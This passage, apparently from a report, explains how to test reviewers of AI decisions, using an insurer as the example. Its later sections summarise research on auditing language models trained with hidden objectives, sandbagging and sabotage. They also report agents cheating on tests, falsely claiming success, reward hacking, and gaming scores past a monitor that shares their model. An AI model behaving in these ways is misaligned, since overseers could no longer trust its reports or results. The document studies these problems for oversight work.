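A second AI model used to check the first may make the same mistakes, even if it comes from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Looking only at questions that both get wrong prevents two accurate models from appearing related just because both are usually right. The study found that models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so between accurate models and between models with the same developer or base architecture.

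*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises the same concern using a different measure of similarity, which also accounts for agreement on correct answers and the probabilities models assign to their answers. Neither kind of measure shows why two models agree. One wrong answer may be more plausible than the others, so that good models choose it even without similar training. Shared errors are still a problem for someone who needs a checker, whatever their cause.

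Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to choosing an AI reviewer. Suppose the insurer's system wrongly pays or refuses 100 of 1,000 reference claims, and the insurer tests two possible reviewers on the same claims.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94% | 88% |
| System's errors that it catches | 55 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Correct decisions that it wrongly disputes | 15 of 900 | 95 of 900 |

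Checker A is more accurate, but B finds 20 more errors. B also raises 80 more false alarms, so the insurer has to decide whether finding those errors is worth the extra work. To decide, it needs a record of which errors each checker catches, not just how many decisions each gets right.

Two checkers may also be nearly independent for one kind of fault but not for another. When Mohl and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as scanners, the two models together found 61% of the unclear answer formats, close to the 59% expected from their separate results if they were independent. For answers that the agent could see, they found 75%, below the expected 83%. The numbers of faults were small, so chance could explain the difference, but an insurer should still test a pair of checkers separately on thresholds, missing data and repair costs.

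### Estimating what two reviewers missed

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist marks some fish, releases them and later catches another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch shows roughly what share of the population the biologist caught the first time.

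Suppose Anna and Ben separately review the same claims. Anna finds 30 errors and Ben finds 24, of which 18 are the same. Anna therefore found 18 of Ben's 24 errors, or 75%. If she also found 75% of all the errors, the total is

30/0.75 = (30 × 24)/18 = 40.

Together they found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so the estimate implies that about four remain. The estimate's standard error is about three, so a total of 45 errors would not be surprising.

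Now suppose the claims also contain 20 underpriced old houses that neither Anna nor Ben can recognise from the files. The real total is 60, but Anna still finds 30 errors, Ben still finds 24, and the overlap is still 18, so the estimate stays at 40. The method estimates how many errors the two reviewers missed among those they could have found, and their overlap gives no information about the rest.

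Even for visible errors, the estimate can be wrong if some are much easier to find than others. Suppose Anna and Ben, working without communicating, each find 90% of 20 easy errors and 30% of 20 hard ones. Each will find about 24 errors, with about 18 in common, which gives an estimate of 32 instead of 40. The estimate is too low because both find mostly the easy errors, so their findings overlap more than they would if all the errors were equally hard to find.

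If Ben can see Anna's notes, the estimate becomes even less accurate, because copying some of her findings increases the overlap and makes the remaining errors look fewer. But if Anna and Ben specialise in different kinds of claim, their overlap is small and the estimate is too high. False alarms usually raise the estimate too, so someone should confirm each reported error before doing the calculation. A low estimate is useful for deciding whether to continue the same kind of review, but it does not justify skipping reference cases or a rule audit.

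### Ways to separate the reviewers

A second check can be independent of some things and not others, such as the AI's answer, the case file or the employer. The insurer can choose a method based on which shared cause of error worries it most.

| Method | What it removes | Main cost | What reviewers may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review | The influence of the AI's answer | Time to decide the case from the beginning | The case file, rules, training and price guide |
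| Different method or data source | Reliance on the same calculation or record | Collecting more evidence, sometimes after a long wait | The definition of a correct answer |
| Another organisation | Local habits and some commercial pressures | Fees, contracts and access to confidential data | Professional assumptions, suppliers and source documents |
| Random cases decided without AI | The AI's influence on a representative group of real decisions | Slower and possibly worse decisions for those customers | Handlers' own biases, including any they learned from the AI |

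**Blind review** is the cheapest to arrange, because the insurer can use its own handlers and hide the AI's answer from them. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times describes a controlled study in which crowdworkers labelled material with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions did not make them faster, but made them more confident and drew their answers towards the model's. The model then scored higher when researchers tested it against these labels. An insurer that builds reference cases from decisions made with the AI's answer on screen could likewise mistake the AI's influence for accuracy.

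Handlers should record their decisions before they see the AI's answer or another handler's. The insurer must also remove other traces of the answer, such as an AI-written summary that emphasises the reasons for refusal. If approving a proposal takes three minutes and deciding a claim from the beginning takes 20, 300 blind reviews need 100 hours instead of 15, so the insurer will probably have to limit blind review to a sample.

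A different method or data source can reveal faults that hiding the model's answer from reviewers cannot. For instance, a builder's invoice can show that an estimate was too low even if the blind reviewers used the same price guide as the model, much as a dosimetry audit can expose a wrong calibration. But invoices take months to arrive, and a household whose claim was refused may never have paid for the repair, so the insurer might have to send a surveyor to some of those houses. The visit still won't reveal a wrong threshold if the surveyor only prices the damage and someone else decides whether the policy covers it.

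Another organisation may notice assumptions that the insurer's staff no longer question. But the 1986 experiment, which involved two universities, shows that changing the institution can achieve little when everyone gets the same specification and finds the same parts difficult. An outside reviewer who uses the insurer's files, its instructions and a model from the same developer may be legally independent but still miss the same errors as the insurer's staff. Before paying for an outside review, the insurer should ask which documents and tools the reviewers will obtain for themselves.

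**A random set of cases decided without AI** can show how the system changes decisions. The legal scholars David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho proposed that government agencies keep such a set for comparison, which they call prospective benchmarking. Unlike in an ordinary blind review, the decisions made without AI take effect, and the cases are chosen at random rather than by a manager.

Suppose the insurer randomly assigns 400 claims to handlers who work without AI, while the system processes 20,000 similar claims. The handlers read the policy and refuse 10% of their claims. In the other group, the wrong wind-speed threshold raises the refusal rate to 15%. The difference is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Someone would still have to examine the refused claims to find out which group was right.

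Comparing group averages would be much less effective for the low repair estimates. If 40 of the 400 claims concern old houses and their repair costs have a standard deviation of £3,000, the average for those 40 has a standard error of about £470, which is more than the £400 shortfall. The insurer can improve the comparison by running the AI on these claims too and storing its answers where handlers cannot see them. If the difference between the handler's figure and the AI's has a standard deviation of £900, the average difference has a standard error of about £140, which is small enough to detect the shortfall. The comparison works only if the handlers price old houses correctly.

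The insurer should start the comparison before most handlers have used the AI, because the tissue experiments by Vicente and Matute found that people can keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Handlers may also take more care with claims they know are part of a test. And if the AI usually makes better decisions than handlers do, customers in the comparison group will usually get worse ones. The insurer might therefore exclude urgent claims, but it would then have no evidence about how the AI affects them.

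### Reviewers with a reason not to find errors

Separate reviewers can still have the same incentive. In the United States, states run the federal food-assistance programme SNAP and review samples of their own cases to measure how often they pay households the wrong amount. Federal staff re-review part of each sample and use the differences to adjust the state's error rate. A state with a persistently high rate can owe the federal government money, so a state reviewer who reports an error may add to the state's costs.

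In 2015 the US Department of Agriculture's inspector general said that states had used consultants and review committees to reduce the number of errors they reported. The department published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016 because of problems with the data. More state reviewers would not have solved this, since they would have been under the same pressure to report fewer errors.

Federal re-review helps because federal staff don't have the state's reason to keep the rate low. But they can still miss an error if they rely on the state's file and the state has left evidence out of it. They need to be able to get some evidence themselves, for example by contacting the household or an employer.

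The insurer could create a similar problem by judging a handler on how few errors a supervisor finds and the supervisor on the team's overall score. A supplier that pays for the review of its own system has an even clearer interest in a low error count. Paying reviewers for each error they report would instead encourage doubtful findings. It is better to pay them the same whatever they find, and to have someone with no stake in the result re-examine a random sample of both the errors they reported and the claims they passed.

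## Testing whether the review would find a fault

Even a review with independent reviewers, a large sample and good records can miss an important fault. The insurer can test its review by planting faults and seeing whether anyone finds them. This checks the people and procedures that oversee the claims system, whereas reference cases test the system itself.

### Single errors and repeated faults

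The simplest test is to add outputs to the handlers' queue that each contain a different, unrelated error. The share that handlers catch estimates reviewer sensitivity, which the insurer needs to choose a sample size. This test doesn't measure whether handlers would recognise a pattern, because the errors don't have one.

To test whether the review would find a systematic fault, the insurer has to build one into the data, a rule or the model, so that the same error recurs whenever certain conditions hold. Suppose the altered system deducts the excess, the part of a loss that the household bears itself, twice on every claim made by phone. As with the missing hotel nights, handlers could correct most of these claims without anyone reporting a problem with phone claims, in which case the review would have failed the test.

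| Where the fault is | What it does | A report that recognises the pattern | A report that identifies the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule | Deducts the excess twice on phone claims | Phone claims come out too low | The rule for phone claims contains a second deduction |
| The data | Swaps day and month in one office's dates | That office refuses many claims as outside the policy period | The office's data feed uses a different date format |
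| The model | Lowers every estimate for a slate roof by 15% | Builders charge more for slate roofs than the system estimates | Something reduces the estimate whenever the roof is slate |

### Running the test

Someone outside the review team should choose the faults, starting with ones that have occurred at the insurer or similar organisations. The score depends largely on which faults are chosen. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Seven errors were missed by every reviewer, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system detected more errors as the errors became more severe. The insurer's test should therefore include subtle faults and missing information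 as well as obviously wrong figures.

The insurer must then check that the fault is there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes such a check on 13 models that other researchers had trained to misbehave in particular ways. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model. Only seven passed. Without this check, an organisation might blame its reviewers for missing a fault that hardly ever occurred.

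Staff should know that tests take place, but not when or where. Some offices or weeks should have no planted fault, so the insurer can count false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) shows why false alarms need counting. When a model's instructions forbade it to deny having a goal, an auditor looking for hidden quirks rarely concluded that the model was normal, even if it had no quirk.

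Before the test, the insurer should write down what counts as catching a wrong output, what counts as recognising the pattern and what counts as identifying the cause, and score the three separately. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test with 65 planted defects in scientific code and 69 changes without a planted defect. The pipeline's checks stopped 64 of the defects. One reviewer in the pipeline rejected 46 of them and gave the planted defect as its reason in 44 cases. It also objected to some changes without a planted defect, but most of those objections were about real weaknesses. A person therefore has to examine reports that don't match a planted fault before counting them as false alarms.

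The insurer should record time to detection both in days and in the number of faulty claims that went through. Faults that nobody finds must stay in the results. If reviewers find eight of ten faults and the insurer averages only those eight times, the review will look faster than it is. The median of all ten avoids this, because the two undetected faults can be ranked as taking longer than the rest.

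No household should lose money because of a test. Running an altered copy of the system on last year's claims is the safest option, but reviewers may guess that old claims are a test. On live claims, the insurer can store the system's real proposal, show handlers the altered one, and hold the payment until someone has restored the original and a different handler has reviewed it. The test needs a fixed end date, whether or not anyone has found the fault. At the end, whoever restored the original proposals removes the fault, confirms that the system gives its original answers on the reference cases, and marks the affected claims so that nobody trains the next model on them.

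### Projected threats at airports

Airports have planted single errors for decades. Threat image projection inserts X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into those of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

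*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. A reliability of 0.9, which is ideal for decisions about individuals, would have required 357 images. By the last half-year, it would have required 728, more than any screener saw. Average scores had risen by then, and screeners differed less. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images.

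The researchers also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who did well on projections did better in these tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the projection score raised the odds of finding the item by nearly half. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener finds 90% of real threats. Some projections are unrealistically easy because they contain visible artefacts. The covert tests also use planted items, and their difficulty depends on what the airport chooses to hide.

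### Why rare faults are easier to miss

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share missed rose from 7% to 30% when the proportion of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Later studies have repeated the finding many times. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. Misses can therefore rise without any loss of ability. For example, suppose a reviewer misses 7% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs. In the standard model of such decisions, a stricter threshold that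 raises misses to 30% also cuts false alarms to about 1%.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. They could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Some researchers object that people who press "nothing there" hundreds of times may start to press it out of habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts that habit explains the effect in some circumstances. Claims handlers may be less affected, because misjudging an insurance claim is a different problem from pressing a key too soon.

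For the insurer, the main problem is that planting many errors can distort the measurement. If 1% of claims are normally wrong and the test raises this to 20%, handlers will probably become more willing to report errors, and their scores will overstate their ordinary performance. Planting errors at a realistic rate makes the test slow. With 2,000 claims a week and 20 handlers, planting errors in 1% of claims produces 100 results for the group in five weeks, but 100 results for each handler would take about two years.

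An organisation might instead plant faults to keep reviewers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets. Only one worked, which was to add short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, to long periods of rare ones, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting extra test images did not improve on having two people read each scan.

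### Auditing games with language models

Auditing games test whether reviewers can recognise a pattern. One team trains a fault into a language model, and another team investigates the model without knowing what the fault is. Projecting fake threat images into airport X-ray scans doesn't test this ability.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with a model that had a hidden objective. The model had learned to chase high scores in training in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. This shows that people can find such a fault, but four teams and one model give little idea of how often they would.

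A team that has learned the answer cannot play again, so researchers have since used AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for searching the training data and examining the model's internals were key to solving the game.

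Later games with people produced very different results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game from the UK AI Security Institute about models that deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, but the opposing team could give them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three harmless ones. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and the ability to train the models, they classified two correctly.

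In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one researcher at Anthropic classified all five models correctly within two hours. Three of them sabotaged the company's work, but nobody had trained them to hide it. The researcher started from about 2,100 test conversations that an AI agent had generated and scored. The agent's summary and average scores clearly exposed only one saboteur. Evidence against the other two appeared in individual conversations but not in the averages, because even the harmless models sometimes behaved badly. The researcher found this evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

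AuditBench gives AI auditors a larger and repeatable test. It contains 56 models, made by training each of 14 behaviours into a language model in four ways. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. An AI agent investigates each model 16 times. It ends each attempt with ten guesses about the trained behaviour and succeeds if any guess is right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58%.

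The agents sometimes had the evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery. Similarly, an insurer's analyst could see that claims made by phone come out low and wrongly blame the call handlers for recording the damage badly.

### How much ten planted faults can show

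Planting a repeated fault takes work, so most organisations will plant only a few. Suppose the insurer plants ten and its review finds eight. The 95% confidence interval for the review's true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. A review with a true rate of 44% would find eight or more of ten faults only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 97% would find eight or fewer about as rarely. If the review found all ten, the lower limit would still be 69%. If it found 80 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%.

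The sample size for testing the review is the number of faults. If one altered rule affects 500 phone claims, the insurer can measure 500 times whether handlers correct a claim, but it gets only one result for whether the review detects the pattern.

Small tests can compare two review designs only if the difference is large. If one design finds eight of ten faults and another finds five of ten, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports a much larger difference. Two groups of four people each had an hour to find errors planted in an AI-written research paper. People with the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 planted errors. People who could also question an AI assistant with access to the full research records found an average of 3.5. Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a good reason to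 test what records reviewers need.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The confidence interval assumes that the planted faults are a random sample of the faults that might occur. Nobody can draw such a sample, because nobody has a list of all the possible faults. Planting more faults makes the estimate more precise for the kinds planted, but doesn't make it apply to other kinds.

AuditBench shows that detection depends heavily on how a behaviour was planted. Across the tools, the AI auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The easiest group had learned from documents describing the behaviour, while the hardest had learned from examples of it and had been trained harder not to confess. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found something similar in medical models with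 a planted gender or race bias. An auditing agent found the bias more often in models that put it into words more readily.

Planted faults can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted through narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually. Taylor and colleagues point out that the opponents in their study were trying to fool the auditors, so the opponents' models may be harder to catch than ones that go wrong by accident. An insurer's faults are mostly accidental, but they can be hard to see for other reasons, such as a missing invoice.

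Copying past faults makes a test more realistic, but the insurer knows only about the faults that somebody found, so its collection will contain few of the kind its review always misses. It should also plant some faults that case files cannot reveal, such as low estimates that only a builder's invoice would contradict. Handlers will miss these, but the test will show whether anyone compares estimates with invoices and how long that takes.

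A high score is good evidence that the review can find faults like the planted ones under similar conditions. It does not show that the system has few faults, or that the review finds the same share of faults that were not planted. A low score is easier to interpret. If nobody notices that every phone claim is short by the same amount, the insurer has little reason to expect its review to find a subtler fault.

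The insurer can check whether the scores predict how well offices catch real errors, as Buser and colleagues did with covert tests. It could have independent experts re-examine a random sample of approved claims from each office. If the offices that find more planted faults also let fewer real errors through, the test measures something useful. If there is no relationship, the insurer may have too few offices to detect one, or its handlers may have become good at spotting planted faults in particular.

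## Reviewing work that people cannot reliably judge

To plant a fault, someone has to know the right answer and change it. Reference cases, rule audits and expert samples also need a trusted source, such as a policy, an invoice or a surveyor. Some questions have no such source when the decision is due. If the insurer asks an AI system how much money to hold against storms in the 2050s, experts can read the report and approve it, but it will be decades before anyone can compare the figure with actual losses. The experts may also all share a wrong assumption about where people will build.

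Research on AI alignment, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has the same difficulty, with more at stake. A leading proposal is to let AI agents do a growing share of this research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that people could check the agents' work extensively and still approve a dangerous system, even if no agent tried to deceive them.

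### The argument, premise by premise

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan that proceeds by generations of agents. Researchers first confirm that one generation is not scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. People and those agents then study the next generation together and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. This estimate is the overall safety assessment. If that probability is high enough, researchers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their own successors. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that an assessment could look convincing but contain systematic errors nobody has noticed. They set aside the possibilities that agents sabotage the research or that nobody finds a solution.

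Some tasks are "crisp", such as writing code for an experiment, because experts can agree on whether the result is correct. Others are "fuzzy", with no clear criteria, though people can still judge many of them well. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, without being able to define one. The difficult tasks are the fuzzy ones that people judge in a systematically flawed way. Bowkis and colleagues put much of alignment research in this group. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers measure substitutes, such as its answers in honesty tests, and then judge how much these reveal about its behaviour in the world.

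Scientists have recovered from bad judgments before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before any evidence contradicts the assessment. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify", because researchers can't simply try something, observe the outcome and adjust.

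Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. If developers reward agents for work that people approve of, the agents learn to avoid the errors people notice. Suppose an agent's early papers contain 80 errors that reviewers would catch and 20 that they would miss. If training removes 90% of the first kind and none of the second, 28 errors remain, and reviewers would catch only eight of them. Reviewers would think the number of errors had fallen by 90%, but it would have fallen by 72%.

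An experiment with an AI judge produced a similar effect. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained a language model on mathematics problems and rewarded it according to how the judge scored its answers. The scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. The researchers could see the fall only because they had the correct answers.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may never check the file names.

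Agents that share weights and training data will also tend to repeat one another's errors, as language models already do. Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, argues elsewhere that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Research by a few closely related models would lose much of that protection. He adds that a long project involves many small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to report, so reviewers can't isolate the doubtful part and check only that.

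One of the two remaining premises is that agents can produce research faster than people can read it, which pressures reviewers to hurry. The other is that a solution for very capable systems might eventually rest on concepts people can't follow, so reviewers couldn't find an error however long they read. This last premise is the most speculative, and the argument still has force without it.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work, but they include only the deceptions that testers caught. Bowkis and colleagues think hidden errors are likely to be a worse problem in AI-written alignment research than in human research, but they infer this from the premises above and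 cite no direct comparison.

### Ten tests with one assumption in common

An assessment can be wrong because one or more of the results behind it are wrong. It can also be wrong when every result is right within its stated uncertainty, if the people or agents who combine the results treat them as more independent than they are. A reviewer who reads one paper at a time might catch the first kind of error but is unlikely to catch the second.

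Suppose ten tests look for the same danger, and each misses it with probability 0.2. If their misses are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, in which case every test misses the danger. Otherwise they work as before. The probability that all *n* tests miss it is then

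0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ.

| Number of tests | Chance that all miss the danger if independent | Chance if one assumption may defeat them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00001% |

After the third test, more tests of the same kind add almost nothing. A single test that doesn't depend on the assumption and also misses 20% of the time would cut the figure from 5% to 1%.

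The difference also affects the final assessment. Suppose researchers initially believe there is a 10% chance that the danger exists, and the tests never raise false alarms. After ten clean results, they would put the chance at about one in 88 million if they assumed independence, but at about one in 180 if they allowed for the shared assumption.

The 5% is a doubt about whether an assumption is true, so past performance may not help to estimate it. If the assumption held for earlier AI systems, the ten tests will have looked independent on all of them, even in trials with planted dangers. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new agent that learns to manipulate its own training. All the papers that had treated this as impossible would become unreliable at the same time.

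Comparing tests in pairs may not be enough to show that they fail independently. Suppose each of three tests misses a danger half the time and any two of them appear unrelated, but the third always misses it when the other two do. All three then miss it a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if their failures were independent.

Trusting all AI-written research less helps, but not enough in this example. A reader who assumed that each test missed the danger half the time would calculate that all ten miss it about 0.1% of the time, when the correct figure is fifty times higher. Readers need to trust the shared assumption less, so someone first has to identify it.

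Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, a type of diagram, as one way to represent how pieces of evidence depend on one another. But people can include only the dependencies they have thought of. An assessment based on a few key papers would have fewer dependencies to map, though if an agent selects the papers, the assessment relies on the agent's judgement about which ones matter.

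### People who check an answer after seeing it

Researchers hope to improve human judgement through scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people or weaker AI systems evaluate stronger ones. In a 2022 experiment, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people without the model or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the result.

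On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered wrongly). They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and the model gets 70% right, whether or not the person knows them. This strategy scores

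40% + 60% × 70% = 82%,

which beats the model even though the person has not detected a single error outside their own knowledge. If the questions become so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the score falls to the model's 70%.

The transcripts don't prove that people did this, since harder questions probably also led to longer conversations. On a second task, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, conversation length made no significant difference. That fits the explanation, because few participants could have already known the answers.

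Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. They got 69% right, significantly less than the model's 75%. People who also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first stated how confident they were in each answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written.

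The list did not help. Participants who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, against 74% for the others. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have given a score of 75%. Experts later examined the lists for the 12 questions the model got wrong, and judged only 39% of the suggested points likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. That can be a sensible reason for one person to become more confident in one answer. Suppose people are 75% confident in an answer, and 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. After a search that finds nothing, they should be about 81% confident. But searches that expose an error should reduce confidence to zero, so average confidence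 across the wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%. In the experiment it rose, probably because participants overestimated how likely their research was to expose an error, or gave too much weight to details that happened to fit.

The participants did become less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, so their research was of some use. There were only 12 wrong answers, so a few misleading web pages could have affected the result. Everyone saw the model's answer before starting their research, so the experiment can't show how much the answer biased the search. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple methods on non-experts and that stronger methods may do better.

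Blind review is the obvious remedy, but it may be hard to arrange for the most important questions. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone judging whether a powerful model is truthful about its own goals already knows how the model would answer, and may be inclined to believe that answer because the model is usually right about other things.

### Automated researchers with measurable targets

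In August 2026, Anthropic published results that seem to favour automated alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and tested the retrained model on three to five public benchmarks.

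A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a model that rose from 40% to 70% on a benchmark would have closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the benchmarks so that a method scored zero overall unless it improved the model on every one. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, as measured by three other tests.

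Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the improvement also appeared on a benchmark the agents never saw. It also appeared on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models nearly always did better than the originals.

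The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method did better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it benefited from chance.

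These results count against a general claim that people can't trust AI-run research. They bear less on Bowkis and colleagues' argument, because people had already made each failure measurable. A wrong idea about how to reduce deception would have led to a poor score, but no score could show whether the benchmarks covered the kinds of deception that matter in a more capable system. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite the Bowkis paper. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized".

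In one of their additional experiments, Chen and colleagues had the agents work with only one benchmark, and the improvements did not carry over to other tests. This shows how much the choice of targets matters. The researchers could see the problem because they had other tests. For a new or very rare failure there may be no other tests, which they name as an unsolved problem.

The most ambitious experiment has a related weakness. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours it reached a safety score of 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released. But the agent was working to improve its score in the simulated conversations, which the main experiment had used as an independent check. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

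The check for cheating was not fully independent either, because Claude Opus 4.8 carried it out and most of the agents were based on the same model. It searched the records of the 1,601 methods the agents had proposed and confirmed 39 cases of cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the check caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning. But if Opus 4.8 classifies a form of cheating as legitimate, both the agent and the monitor would probably fail to recognize it.

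Some researchers think that ordinary methods can check much of alignment research. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that experimental alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Anthropic's study supports that view for failures that someone has already described and measured. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents will eventually design the measures too. A flaw in one measure would then affect every study that used it.

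### A debate that allows for human error

Debate is a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a judge. The idea is that a judge who could not have found a flaw alone may recognise it once the opposing system points it out. This fails if the judge is systematically wrong about the questions that decide the argument. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to tolerate such errors as long as there are not too many.

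Let *H*(*x*) be the answer that people give to question *x*, and let μ describe how often each question comes up. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions:

Pr(*H*(*x*) is wrong) ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from μ.

Nobody needs to know which questions these are. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total, with any answers he likes.

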